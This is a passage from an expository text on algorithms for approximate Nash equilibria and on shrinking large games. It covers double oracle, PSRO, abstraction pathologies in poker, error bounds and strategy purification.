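When ε is large, a small part of the game is enough to find an ε-equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than ε by switching strategies. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) describes an early example that needs only three strategies. The method starts with any row, finds player 2's best reply to it, and then finds player 1's best reply to that column. Player 2 plays the column, and player 1 plays each of the two rows with probability 1/2. The second row is a best reply to the column, so player 1 can gain by switching only when playing the first row. The column is a best reply to the first row,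 so player 2 can gain by switching only when player 1 plays the second row. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, neither player can gain more than 1/2 on average.

No fixed number of strategies per player can guarantee an ε below 1/2 in every game, so better methods must use larger mixtures. These methods lowered the guaranteed ε to 0.382, 0.364, 0.3393 and then 1/3. The guarantee of about 0.31 mentioned earlier comes from Li and Li's algorithm, which OpenAI's Codex proposed and analysed under their direction.

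Much smaller errors probably require more than polynomial time. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proves that for some fixed ε above zero, any algorithm that finds an ε-approximate equilibrium needs roughly *n* to the power log *n* steps. The proof assumes, as Deng and colleagues do, that the basic PPAD problem takes close to exponential time. It turns a PPAD problem of size *s* into a game with about 2^√*s* strategies per player. At that size, *n* to the power log *n* is about 2^*s*, so a much faster algorithm for the game would solve the PPAD problem in less than exponential time.

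Rubinstein's result left open whether the exponent must grow with 1/ε² as ε shrinks. Earlier techniques showed only that it must grow with 1/ε. Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, closes this gap with results generated by OpenAI's GPT-5.6. If a second conjecture, known as PCP for PPAD, also holds, no algorithm can improve the exponent (log *n*)/ε² by more than a negligible amount when ε shrinks towards zero but stays well above 1/√*n*. Deng and colleagues cite an OpenAI preprint that reports a proof of that conjecture.

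These worst-case results show that no method can quickly find a good small part of every two-player game, but they don't rule out methods that work well on most games people care about. They also don't apply to zero-sum games, where the remaining obstacle is the size of the payoff table.

### The double oracle algorithm

McMahan, Gordon and Blum's double oracle algorithm builds the part gradually and uses the general test to decide when to stop. It works as follows:

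1. Choose at least one starting strategy for each player.
2. Solve the restricted game that contains only the chosen strategies.
3. For each player, find a best reply in the full game to the opponent's mixture from step 2.
4. If neither reply earns its player more than the current mixture does, stop. Otherwise add the replies to the restricted game and go back to step 2.

An oracle here is any procedure that returns a best reply, and the algorithm uses one for each player. Each mixture's payoff against the best reply to it also gives a bound on the value, as it does when a check fails.

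Here is the three-by-three game again, with player 1's payoffs:

| | c1 | c2 | c3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **r1** | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| **r2** | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| **r3** | 2 | −3 | 5 |

Starting from r1 and c1, the algorithm takes three rounds:

| Round | Restricted game | Its equilibrium | Bounds on the value | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | r1 against c1 | r1 and c1 | −1 and 2 | r3 and c2 |
| **2** | r1, r3 against c1, c2 | r1 and c2 | −1 and 1 | r2 |
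| **3** | r1, r2, r3 against c1, c2 | Equal mixtures of r1 and r2 and of c1 and c2 | 0 and 0 | Nothing |

In the first round, player 1's best reply to c1 is r3, which gives player 1 a payoff of 2, and player 2's best reply to r1 is c2, which limits player 1 to −1. In the second round, c2 is better than c1 for player 2 against both rows, and r1 is player 1's better row against c2, so r1 and c2 form the equilibrium. Player 2 has no better reply to r1 than c2, but player 1 can earn 1 against c2 with r2. We already checked the third round's equilibrium against r3 and c3 and neither player can gain, so the algorithm stops.

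The algorithm never added c3. It did add r3, which no equilibrium uses, because r3 was the best reply to a bad early strategy.

The final answer is exact because the algorithm stops only when neither player can earn more by switching to any strategy in the full game, which is the general test for a restricted game. The algorithm must eventually stop because every round that doesn't stop adds at least one new strategy, and the game has finitely many. *CAP-DO* (2026) states that the number of rounds is at most the number of strategies missing at the start. With 1,000 strategies per player and ten each at the start, that bound is 1,980.

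The starting strategies affect only the algorithm's speed. For families of related games, *CAP-DO* uses a trained model to predict promising starting strategies for each new game, then runs the algorithm as usual. Poor predictions add rounds, but the final check against the full game still catches any mistake.

In a three-by-three game, the method doesn't really save work, because finding each best reply meant looking at a whole row or column of the table. It saves work when we can calculate a best reply without listing the strategies. In McMahan, Gordon and Blum's problem of a robot avoiding hidden sensors, a strategy is a route, and there are far too many to list. But if we fix the probabilities of the sensor positions, each stretch of ground has a known average cost, and finding the best route is an ordinary planning problem. The algorithm turns a two-player game into a series of problems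 with one decision maker, plus some small games.

### Why it can be slow

Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, report that the double oracle algorithm usually needs only tens or hundreds of rounds, even in games too large to write out in full. They also construct games in which it needs exponentially many rounds.

In one of them, each player names a whole number from 0 to *n* − 1. The player with the higher number wins 1 unit from the other, or 2 units if the number is higher by exactly one, and equal numbers tie. The only equilibrium is for both players to name the highest number. Suppose the algorithm starts with 0 for each player. The best reply to 0 is 1, because it wins 2 units while any higher number wins only 1. With 0 and 1 in the restricted game, both players name 1, and the best reply is 2. The algorithm continues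 to add one number at a time until it reaches *n* − 1.

Zhang and Sandholm then describe this game much more compactly by having players choose their numbers one binary digit at a time. With 30 digits, there are about a billion numbers, but the rules need only a few dozen states to describe. Starting from 0, the algorithm takes about a billion rounds. Stopping early doesn't help, because until the last round a player can always gain 2 units by naming the next number. Choosing the starting numbers at random reduces the number of rounds by only a constant factor on average.

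Even if a game has an equilibrium in which each player uses only one strategy, the algorithm may still have to add almost every strategy because of the path that the best replies follow.

Other slow examples depend on how the algorithm breaks ties. Suppose the higher number always wins exactly 1 unit. Every higher number is then a best reply, and the algorithm climbs slowly only if it always picks the next one. Picking one at random would skip most of the numbers. For games with a tree of moves, such as poker, Zhang and Sandholm's slow zero-sum example requires unlucky choices of the starting point, the equilibrium of the restricted game, and the best replies.

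That example also relies on adding replies that gain nothing, so it no longer works if the algorithm adds a reply only when it improves the player's payoff by some minimum amount. Nobody knows whether this change guarantees a reasonable number of rounds in every zero-sum game tree.

The algorithm is also slow, though less severely, when an equilibrium needs many strategies. In a version of the guessing game, player 1 chooses a string of binary digits and player 2 wins by guessing the whole string. An exact solution needs every string, so the number of rounds to reach one doubles with each extra digit. But after 2*t* rounds the algorithm has a 1/*t*-equilibrium, so 200 rounds are enough for an error of 0.01, whatever the length of the string.

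In game trees, another remedy is to combine moves from different plans. Suppose a player can hold any of 13 cards and has two plans that differ in their move for every card. The ordinary algorithm lets the player follow one plan or the other. A variant called extensive-form double oracle lets the player take either plan's move with each card, which gives 2¹³, or 8,192, combinations. The number of rounds it needs is at most proportional to the number of situations in which a player might have to decide.

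### When a computer has to learn the best replies

In many games, nobody can calculate an exact best reply. The rules may exist only as a computer simulation, such as a video game or a market with trading programs. In 2017 Lanctot and colleagues introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which replace the exact steps of double oracle with approximate ones. A policy is a strategy in the form of a program, often a neural network, that chooses a move based on what the player has observed so far.

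*Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2025) describes the basic loop. The analyst keeps an empirical game, which is a payoff table estimated by running the simulator with each combination of the policies found so far. A solver uses this table to pick a mixture of policies for each player. Reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, then trains a reply to the opponents' mixtures. The analyst adds the new policies to the table, runs simulations to estimate their payoffs, and repeats.

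PSRO therefore also selects the strategies to include in a simulated game, which analysts used to do by hand. DeepMind similarly trained a league of agents against one another to build AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II. Variants of PSRO have produced strong players of Barrage Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces.

With estimated payoffs and trained replies, the check at the end is no longer exact. If every payoff estimate is within δ of the truth, the trained reply earns within η of the true best reply, and the trained reply shows no gain in the estimated payoffs, then the current mixtures form a (2δ + η)-equilibrium. The proof is the earlier one for payoff errors, with η added for the trained reply's shortfall. More simulations make δ smaller, but the analyst usually can't measure η, because that would require knowing the best reply. When a run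 stops because training found no improvement, it may have found an equilibrium, or the training may have failed.

This problem arises in *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026), which studies a game where one side chooses what each member of its team can see. Its search for the best choice is only approximate, so the paper calls its result an approximate equilibrium of the estimated game. It also mentions the common shortcut of stopping when the restricted game's value hardly changes between rounds. In the bigger-number game, that rule would stop the algorithm after two rounds, because the restricted game's value is 0 from the start.

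PSRO also allows any solver for the restricted game, and the choice matters. Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026) argue in *Virtual Double Oracle* that we should think of the whole process as continuous learning with a growing list of strategies, since in practice programs rarely solve each restricted game exactly. A common learning rule, multiplicative weights, gives each strategy a weight. After every round, it multiplies that weight by a factor that is larger the more the strategy would have earned in that round. The player uses strategies in proportion to their weights.

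When a new strategy is added, an earlier method called Online Double Oracle resets all the weights to be equal, which discards what the player has learned. Wang and colleagues instead give the new strategy the weight it would have had if it had been on the list from the beginning. They can do this without replaying past rounds because, in a two-player game, a strategy's total payoff against all of the opponent's past play equals its payoff against the opponent's average strategy, multiplied by the number of rounds. If two old strategies have weights 2 and 1 and the new strategy's reconstructed weight is 3, the player uses them with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. A reset would give each of them 1/3.

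With *k* strategies on the larger list after *T* rounds, the earlier method's error is of order √(*k* ln *k* / *T*), and the new method's is of order √(*k* / *T*). The second bound assumes that newly added strategies don't keep taking over almost all of the play, which Wang and colleagues support with measurements. The bound also covers only switches to strategies already on the list. In their experiments on payoff tables, small poker games and the card game Goofspiel, reducing the influence of the past worked better than either a full reset or keeping the full history, which can put nearly all the weight on a few strategies.

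Another 2026 paper, *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, generates several candidate strategies in each round and then selects which to add to the list. If the best replies are exact and there are enough candidates, the method needs at most about 2 + 2*S* rounds, where *S* is the size of the equilibrium's support. In the bigger-number game, *S* is 1, which gives about four rounds instead of a billion. But this bound doesn't count the work of generating and comparing candidates within each round, which could be large.

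### Keeping the order of moves

A payoff table treats each policy as a single choice and ignores the order of moves. Konicki and colleagues instead represent the empirical game as a small tree that includes only a few important events and decisions. Each branch stands for a whole trained policy that handles the details in the simulator. Adding every new policy at every decision point could make the tree grow exponentially, so they add new policies only at a few selected points.

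A tree also lets the analyst choose a better equilibrium to train against. In the market-entry game, one Nash equilibrium has the firm staying out for fear of a price war that the incumbent would not want to start. A subgame perfect equilibrium rules this out by requiring the players to be in equilibrium in every part of the game that can be treated as a separate game, even if play never reaches it. In experiments that included a bargaining game with private valuations and outside offers, training against subgame perfect equilibria approached an equilibrium faster than training against ordinary Nash equilibria. A likely reason is that a Nash equilibrium can include poor moves in parts of the tree that play doesn't reach, and a reply trained against such moves is less useful later.

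Bargaining is not a zero-sum game, so the double oracle's bounds on the value do not apply. The stopping rule still applies because it is the general test. However, the restricted game may have several equilibria, and which one the solver returns affects which policies the analyst finds next.

### Continuous strategies

Prices, bids and positions can take any value in a range, so a player may have infinitely many strategies. The double oracle algorithm can still run, but it is no longer guaranteed to run out of strategies to add.

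Suppose two players each pick a number from 0 to 1, and player 2 pays player 1 the square of the difference. In equilibrium, player 2 picks 1/2 and player 1 picks 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the value of the game is 1/4.

If both players start with 0, the first round adds 1 for player 1 and the second adds 1 for player 2. In the third round, both mix 0 and 1 equally, and the algorithm adds player 2's best reply, 1/2. In the fourth round, player 2 uses 1/2, as in the true equilibrium. But player 1 now has many optimal strategies in the restricted game, since picking 1 with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4, and 0 otherwise, guarantees a payoff of 1/4 against 0, 1/2 and 1.

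If the solver returns a probability of 1/2, the algorithm stops with the exact answer. If it returns 1/4, player 2's best reply is the number 1/4, which the algorithm adds next. Player 1's probability must then be at least 3/8, and if the solver returns 3/8, the next round requires at least 7/16. The distance from 1/2 halves each time but never reaches zero. Player 2's possible gain is the square of that distance and falls from 1/16 in the fourth round to less than 0.001 in the seventh.

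The bounds on the value can also get worse from one round to the next. Player 1's mixture guarantees 1/4 in the third round but only 3/16 in the fourth, if the solver picks 1/4. Keeping the best strategy found so far for each player avoids the problem here. Player 1's strategy from the third round and player 2's from the fourth guarantee the same value, so together they are an exact equilibrium.

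Adam and colleagues proved in 2021 that the algorithm reaches any chosen accuracy in finitely many rounds for two-player zero-sum games with continuous payoffs on bounded ranges that include their endpoints. Kroupa and Votroubek extended this to more players in 2023. Martin and Sandholm (2024) point out in *Simultaneous incremental support adjustment and metagame solving* that two steps still take a lot of computation: solving the restricted game, which grows in every round, and finding the best reply among all possible strategies, which can be intractable when a strategy consists of many numbers.

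Martin and Sandholm therefore keep the number of strategies per player fixed and change the strategies themselves. Each step slightly adjusts the probabilities to reduce what players could gain by switching within the restricted game. It also shifts the strategies in whatever direction raises their payoffs, with more weight on those that are doing well. In the squared-difference game, player 2's numbers could move towards 1/2, where the ordinary algorithm may keep adding 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on. The method needs only constant memory, but the analyst has to guess in advance how many strategies an equilibrium requires. Because the method looks only for small improvements, it never checks the whole range for a better reply, so measuring the error in its answer requires a separate search.

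## How are poker-sized games shrunk, and what goes wrong?

Two-player Texas hold'em has driven much of the research on shrinking games. Each player gets two private cards, and five public cards appear in three stages (three cards, then one, then one). The players bet before the first stage and after each one. In limit hold'em all bets have fixed sizes, while in no-limit hold'em a player can bet any amount up to all their chips. A full strategy needs move probabilities for each information set. *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games* (Kroer and Sandholm, 2018) puts the number of information sets at about 10¹⁴ for the limit game and 10¹⁶¹ for the no-limit game. The largest game solved by 2014 with the leading method had 3.8 × 10¹⁰, according to *Asymmetric Abstractions for Adversarial Settings* (Bard, Johanson and Bowling, 2014). Limit hold'em has more than 8,000 times as many.

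Sandholm (2015), in *Abstraction for Solving Large Incomplete-Information Games*, describes the usual approach in three steps:

1. Build an abstraction, which is a smaller game that treats different positions as the same or allows fewer moves.
2. Compute an approximate equilibrium of the abstraction.
3. Map the strategy back and play it in the full game.

The leading method for the second step is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). A computer plays the game against itself many times, and in each information set it shifts probability towards the moves that would have earned more so far. In two-player zero-sum games whose players forget nothing, the average of its strategies approaches an equilibrium. CFR stores numbers for every move in every information set, so the computer's memory limits the size of the abstraction.

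Exploitability measures how well the resulting strategy works in the full game. It is how much less than the game's value the strategy earns against an opponent who plays the best reply to it, so an optimal strategy has an exploitability of 0. Finding a best reply in the full game is much easier than finding an equilibrium, but limit hold'em is so large that researchers had no practical way to find a best reply until 2011.

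### Merging positions without loss

Leduc hold'em is a small poker game that researchers use for tests. Its six cards are two kings, two queens and two jacks. Each player gets one private card, and one public card follows. A player whose card matches the public card wins, and otherwise the higher card wins. The king of hearts and the king of spades do equally well against every hand, so players can ignore suits.

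Gilpin and Sandholm turned this idea into a general method in 2007. It applies to games like poker, where all bets are public and the ranking of the hands decides who wins. Two complete deals are isomorphic if they lead to the same payoffs against every hand the opponent could hold. Two incomplete deals are isomorphic if we can pair up the cards that might come next so that each pair leads to isomorphic deals. The algorithm starts with the last card and works backwards, merging isomorphic deals.

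These mergers create no false equilibria. Suppose Bob ignores suits. Then any way of betting earns Ann the same with the king of hearts as with the king of spades, so a change that helps her with one king helps her equally with the other. In the merged game, she can already change how she plays both kings at once. If she can't gain there, she can't gain in the original, so the merger passes the general test. The merged game loses any equilibrium in which players treat the two kings differently, but the value stays the same.

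Gilpin and Sandholm tested the method on Rhode Island hold'em, in which each player gets one private card from a full deck and two public cards follow. The game tree has 3.1 billion nodes, and its linear program had about 91 million rows and as many columns. Merging isomorphic deals cut both numbers to about 1.2 million, and they could then solve the game exactly.

Merging deals that differ only in the names of the suits does not shrink Texas hold'em enough. There are 24 ways to relabel the four suits, so at most 24 deals merge into one. This reduces the 1,326 combinations of two private cards to the 169 starting hands mentioned earlier. Once all five public cards are dealt, a player's private and public cards can come in about 56 billion ways. *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall*, a 2026 paper by Fu, Yin and colleagues, counts 2.4 billion after the merger. Limit hold'em still has more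 than 10¹³ information sets.

### Ignoring information that does not affect payoffs

Players can sometimes ignore information even when positions really differ. *Using Reasoning Patterns to Simplify Games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2008) builds on a 2007 result by Pfeffer and Gal. If players may use only strategies that ignore information with no effect on their own payoffs, at least one Nash equilibrium of the original game survives, but others may not.

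In Antos and Pfeffer's example, Ann and Carl see a card that is high, medium or low, and each sends Bob a message about it that may be false. Bob then guesses the card and wins 30 dollars if he is right. Ann gets 10 dollars if Bob guesses high, 5 if he guesses medium and 1 if he guesses low, whatever the card is. Carl gets 30 dollars if his message differs from Bob's guess.

The card does not affect Ann's payoff, so she has no reason to let it affect her message, and Bob can ignore her. Carl then cares only about what Bob will guess, so Bob can ignore Carl too. The game splits into two small ones, one in which Bob guesses without any information and one in which Carl tries to avoid Bob's guess. When more players like Carl join, the full tree grows exponentially, but each adds only one more small game.

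The original game has an equilibrium in which Ann always says "high", Bob believes her, and Carl names one of the other two. The simplified game can't represent this equilibrium, because Bob no longer hears Ann. Bob can still guess "high" every time, which gives everyone the same payoffs as in the original. But if an analyst picks the equilibrium in which Bob guesses at random, Ann's average payoff falls from $10 to $5.33.

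### Three kinds of lossy abstraction

Lossless methods leave hold'em too large, so programs also merge positions that differ. Most often, they sort hands into groups and play every hand in a group the same way. Bard and colleagues use a standard measure called hand strength, the chance of beating a randomly drawn opposing hand. They sort hands by the average of the square of their final strength, because this favours weak hands that may become strong. A hand that is sure to end with a strength of 0.5 scores 0.25, while one that is equally likely to end at 0 or 1 scores 0.5.

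Using five groups in each betting round reduces limit hold'em to 3.6 million information sets, which take 140 megabytes of memory in CFR. Twelve groups give 119 million information sets, which take 4.7 gigabytes. Even the larger abstraction is about 2.7 million times smaller than the full game.

In no-limit hold'em, programs also have to limit the bet sizes, typically to a few such as pot-sized and all-in. Mapping back to the full game is then harder, because a real opponent may make a bet that the abstraction doesn't include, and the program has to treat it as one of the included sizes. Sandholm calls this "a significant weakness", because opponents who choose awkward sizes can win a lot even from the best programs.

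Ganzfried and Sandholm proposed a rule in 2013 that most leading teams adopted. Let the pot be 1, and suppose the opponent bets *x*, which lies between the two nearest known bets *A* and *B*. The program treats the bet as *A* with probability

(*B* − *x*)(1 + *A*) / ((*B* − *A*)(1 + *x*))

and as *B* otherwise. Bluffing explains the formula. An opponent who bluffs with a bet of *x* wins 1 if the player folds and loses *x* if the player calls, so bluffing gains nothing when the player calls with probability 1/(1 + *x*). If the player calls the known bets with the matching probabilities, 1/(1 + *A*) and 1/(1 + *B*), the formula makes the overall chance of a call exactly 1/(1 + *x*).

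Suppose the reduced game includes a pot-sized bet and an all-in bet of 99 times the pot, and the opponent bets 50 times the pot. The formula treats this as a pot-sized bet only 2% of the time. A simple rule based on distance would do so half the time, so the program would call far too often.

A third kind of abstraction makes the player forget earlier rounds. Suppose a program has room for 625 groups of hands in the last betting round. If the player must remember which of five groups the hand belonged to in each of the three earlier rounds, there are 125 histories to distinguish, which leaves only five groups per history for the current hand. A player who forgets the earlier groups can use all 625 for the current hand. Game theorists call this imperfect recall, and it can also make sense for people who find thinking effortful.

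When players forget information they once had, a game has imperfect recall, and Kroer and Sandholm note that finding an equilibrium in such games is NP-hard, even with two players and zero-sum payoffs. In practice, developers still run CFR on the abstraction and test how well the resulting strategy plays.

### When a finer abstraction gives a worse strategy

As computers improved, poker teams solved larger and larger abstractions, assuming this would make their strategies stronger. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) tested that assumption in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, using Leduc hold'em, which is small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. In this game, each player puts in one chip before the deal. Bets are two chips in the first round and four in the second, with at most two bets or raises per round.

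The solved abstractions could give the two players different amounts of detail. At one level, a player knows only whether the private card is a king. At the next level, the player knows its rank. At both levels, once the public card appears, the player learns only whether it matches the private card. At the finest level, the player sees everything they would see in the full game.

The table gives the exploitability of the first player's strategy in the full game, in thousandths of a two-chip bet per hand. For scale, a player who folds every hand loses 500 on this measure.

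| | Opponent knows king or not | Opponent knows rank | Opponent sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player knows king or not** | 272.2 | 274.1 | 69.0 |
| **Player knows rank** | 401.3 | 359.9 | 55.2 |
| **Player sees everything** | 348.9 | 491.0 | 0 |

If both players can tell only kings from other cards, the exploitability is 272.2. If both know the exact rank, it rises to 359.9, although the second abstraction keeps every distinction the first one makes. If the player sees everything and the abstract opponent knows only the rank, it reaches 491.0, about as bad as folding every hand.

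An abstraction can have many equilibria, and the solver might have returned unusually exploitable ones, so Waugh and colleagues also calculated the least exploitable equilibrium strategy of each abstraction. The choice of equilibrium can matter a lot. When the player sees everything and the opponent can tell only jacks from other cards, the solver's strategy is exploitable for 345.7 and the least exploitable one for 232.9. But the main result did not change. When both players know the rank, even the least exploitable strategy is exploitable for 357.7, still far more than 272.2.

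Limiting bet sizes produced the same problem. In a no-limit version of the game with 12 chips each, Waugh and colleagues allowed both players only some of the 12 possible bet sizes. With all-in as the only bet, the strategy was exploitable for 238.0 thousandths of a chip. Adding a pot-sized bet raised exploitability to 373.3. Adding a half-pot bet as well lowered it to 185.4, and adding a bet of twice the pot lowered it to 94.0.

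### Why refinement can hurt

In the last column of the table, where the opponent sees everything, more detail for the player always helps. Waugh and colleagues prove that it never hurts in any two-player zero-sum game in which nobody forgets anything. If the abstract opponent has every strategy of the full game, the value of the abstract game equals what the player's equilibrium strategy for it guarantees in the full game. Giving the player more strategies can't lower that value, because the old ones are still available.

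The argument fails once the opponent's side is restricted too. As the three-by-three game showed, the value can then move either way. It no longer measures what the player's strategy guarantees, but the solver still maximizes it. Waugh and colleagues show the effect with this zero-sum game, where the numbers are player 1's payoffs:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
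| **B** | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

If player 1 plays B with probability *p*, the expected payoffs against the four columns are 7, 2 + 8*p*, 8 − 3*p* and 6*p*. In the full game the best choice is *p* = 8/9, which guarantees an expected payoff of 16/3, or about 5.33.

Suppose the abstraction gives player 2 only columns a and b. Then any *p* from 5/8 to 1 is optimal and appears to guarantee 7. In the full game, these strategies guarantee between 3.75 and 5.33, and they include the true optimum.

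If we add column c, the only optimal strategy is *p* = 6/11. The value of the abstraction falls from 7 to 6.36, which is closer to the true value, but the new strategy guarantees only 3.27 in the full game, less than any previously optimal strategy does. Player 2 can now use column c to punish player 1 for playing B too often, but the abstraction still lacks column d, which player 2 would use to punish playing A too often.

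Adding a strategy for player 1 can hurt player 1 even more. If player 1 has only B and player 2 has only c, player 1 plays B, which guarantees 5 in the full game. If we add A, player 1 switches to it because it earns 8 against c. But in the full game player 2 can reply with d, and player 1 gets nothing.

### Full-size poker

Leduc hold'em might have been an unrepresentative test game. Sandholm reports that in large games such as Texas hold'em, finer abstractions have generally produced programs that win more against other programs and lose less in the worst case. Bard and colleagues found the same in limit hold'em when they gave both players the same number of groups. Exploitability, the worst-case loss, fell from 317 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory bets) with five groups per round to 313 with eight and 289 with twelve. A player who always folds loses 750.

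The problem returned when the two sides had different numbers of groups. The table shows five of the twelve strategies that Bard and colleagues compared. The last column gives each strategy's average winnings against the others, in the same units.

| Groups for the player | Groups for the opponent | Exploitability | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 5 | 317 | −16 |
| **12** | 12 | 289 | 16 |
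| **5** | 12 | 234 | −20 |
| **12** | 5 | 436 | 19 |
| **12** | No grouping | 87 | −12 |

Among players who prepare for an opponent with twelve groups, one with five groups is less exploitable than one with twelve. Reducing the player's own detail therefore improved the worst case, as it did in Leduc hold'em.

Low exploitability also trades off against high winnings. The least exploitable strategy in the test, with an exploitability of 87, lost narrowly to the strategy from the smallest abstraction, which had five groups a side. The strategy with the highest average winnings was also the most exploitable. Preparing for a very capable opponent makes a player cautious, and a cautious player wins less from opponents who make mistakes. Bard and colleagues suggest giving more memory to the opponent's side if the worst case matters most, and to the player's own side if the aim is to beat ordinary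 programs.

### Bounds on the error

Kroer and Sandholm prove a bound on how much error merging information sets can introduce, even when the merging makes players forget things they knew. Their bound extends the earlier result that if payoffs are wrong by at most δ, an equilibrium of the altered game is a 2δ-equilibrium of the original.

To use the bound, the analyst has to match every possible ending after one merged information set with an ending after the other. There are three kinds of error:

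- Payoff error is the average difference between the payoffs of matched endings.
- Transition error is the difference between the probabilities of later chance events, multiplied by the payoffs at stake.
- Distribution error is the difference between the probabilities of the positions the player might already be in, again multiplied by the payoffs at stake.

The bound sums the errors over the decisions a player makes along a path through the game. Each decision adds twice its payoff error, twice its transition error and once its distribution error. If a player makes at most four decisions, and the only error is an average payoff difference of 0.01 at each, an equilibrium of the abstraction is at worst a 0.08-equilibrium of the original. An earlier bound grew with the total number of information sets, which would make it useless for a game the size of hold'em.

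Because the bound uses an average payoff error, an analyst can group a pair of aces with a pair of kings and keep a pair of twos apart. Kings and twos each lose to some hand that aces would beat, so their largest possible difference from aces is the same. But kings lose to far fewer hands than twos, so their average difference from aces is much smaller.

Kroer and Sandholm tested the bound on die-roll poker, in which each player privately rolls a die, bets, rolls again and bets again, and the higher total wins. Before the last round of betting, a player who remembers everything can be in 36 situations, one for each pair of rolls. The researchers grouped these situations to minimize the bound. With one or two groups, the bound was larger than the biggest payoff in the game, so it was uninformative. With eight groups, it was smaller than the amount a player loses by always folding, and with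 eleven it was zero. There are eleven possible totals, from 2 to 12, so a player can forget the separate rolls and remember only their sum without any loss.

They then made the two players' rolls correlated, so that merging situations also changed the probabilities of what the opponent held, and ran CFR on the best abstractions. Even with the strongest correlation, the two players' possible gains from switching strategies totaled only about 0.25 chips, compared with 1 chip for always folding. The bounds were up to about a hundred times larger than the actual errors.

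The bound requires matched endings to involve the same moves by the other players in the abstraction. Kroer and Sandholm show why some such condition is necessary in *A Unified Framework for Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds*. In a version of their example, a coin toss puts Ann in room 1 or room 2, where she goes left or right. Bob sees everything and then decides whether Ann gets 1 or 0. He earns an extra 0.01 if he gives her 1 for going left in room 1 or right in room 2, or gives her 0 in the other two cases.

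Merging the two rooms lowers Ann's payoff by half a unit, even though payoffs in the rooms never differ by more than 0.01. In the original game, she goes left in room 1 and right in room 2 and always gets 1. If she can't tell the rooms apart, Bob rewards her only half the time, whatever she does, because he behaves differently in each room.

The best abstractions for real poker do not meet the condition, so the bound does not cover them. The later paper also gives an exact error formula that does not require the condition. However, the formula depends on the strategies the players end up using, so an analyst can apply it only after solving the abstraction.

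### Rounding off the solution

An equilibrium of an abstraction may contain very precise probabilities that make sense only in the abstraction. *Strategy Purification and Thresholding* (Ganzfried, Sandholm and Waugh, 2012) tests two ways of ignoring them. Purification always plays the move with the highest probability. Thresholding drops only moves whose probability is below some cut-off, such as 15%, and scales up the probabilities of the others.

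One experiment used 1.5 million zero-sum games with four strategies per player and random payoffs between −1 and 1. Each game was shrunk by deleting the last row and the last column. Player 1 then played an equilibrium strategy of the smaller game against player 2's equilibrium strategy in the full game. Player 1 lost 0.0549 on average with this strategy and 0.0510, about 7% less, after purification, which means always playing the strategy's most likely action. Purification helped in 17% of the games, hurt in 11% and made no difference in 71%.

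Purification often makes no difference because, in an equilibrium of the full game, all the strategies a player uses earn the same against the opponent's equilibrium strategy. If the smaller game's solution mixes only those strategies, any one of them does as well as the mixture. Purification can matter only when the mixture includes a strategy that the full game's equilibrium does not use.

In one of their examples, which uses a deleted column R, it matters a great deal:

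| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 2 | 0 | −31 |
| **D** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

When the reduced game leaves out R, player 1 plays U a third of the time. In the full game, player 2 always chooses R, and player 1 loses 11 on average with this mixture. Purification removes U from the mixture, so player 1 loses only 1. Ganzfried and colleagues also show that in other games purification can do arbitrarily worse than the original mixture.

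In Leduc hold'em, purification improved 19 of 24 abstract strategies against an equilibrium opponent. The best strategy before purification lost 43.8 thousandths of a bet per hand, and the best one after lost 1.9. At the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, a program that used purification won the two-player no-limit contest ranked by total winnings.

A strategy that does well against an equilibrium opponent may still be easy to exploit, because that opponent doesn't try to exploit mistakes. Ganzfried and colleagues also measured exploitability for two limit hold'em programs. Their own program's exploitability fell from 464 to 350 with purification, and to 318 with a 15% cut-off. The University of Alberta program's rose from 235 to 437 with purification. A likely explanation is that rounding removes errors caused by a coarse abstraction, but a strategy from a finer one needs its mixed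 moves to hide which cards the player holds.

### How programs reduced their dependence on abstraction

In January 2015, Bowling, Burch, Johanson and Tammelin reported in *Science* that they had solved limit hold'em without lossy abstraction. They merged only deals that were identical except for the names of the suits, and used a faster version of CFR and heavy data compression to handle the game that remained. Their strategy's exploitability was below one thousandth of a big blind per hand, compared with 87 thousandths for the best strategy in the table above.

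No-limit hold'em is far too large for this approach. In 2017 Libratus, a program by Brown and Sandholm, beat four top professionals at the two-player game. It started with a strategy from an abstraction of the whole game. When a hand reached its later rounds, Libratus built a more detailed abstraction of the part that remained and solved it during play. It could also add the opponent's actual bet to the new abstraction instead of treating it as a different size.

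Solving one part of a poker game separately is risky because the right way to play it depends on which hands the opponent would bring there. A program that assumes the opponent follows the original plan can repeat the earlier mistake in Matching Pennies, where treating player 1 as a fixed coin toss made "always heads" look safe for player 2. Libratus avoided this by comparing each new solution with what the opponent could have earned under the original plan, so that the opponent could gain little or nothing by bringing different hands there.

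### Hand abstraction in 2025 and 2026

Programs like Libratus still group hands, and Fu and colleagues argue that the leading grouping methods discard too much information. These methods describe a hand by its chances of winning now and in later rounds and ignore how it developed. The next table gives the number of distinct kinds of hand in Texas hold'em if we merge only hands that differ just in the names of their suits, if we use such a method at its finest setting, and if we add the same information about earlier rounds.

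| Cards seen by the player | Suits merged only | History ignored | History included |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two private cards** | 169 | 169 | 169 |
| **Plus three public cards** | 1,286,792 | 1,137,132 | 1,241,210 |
| **Plus a fourth** | 55,190,538 | 2,337,912 | 42,040,233 |
| **Plus a fifth** | 2,428,287,420 | 20,687 | 638,585,633 |

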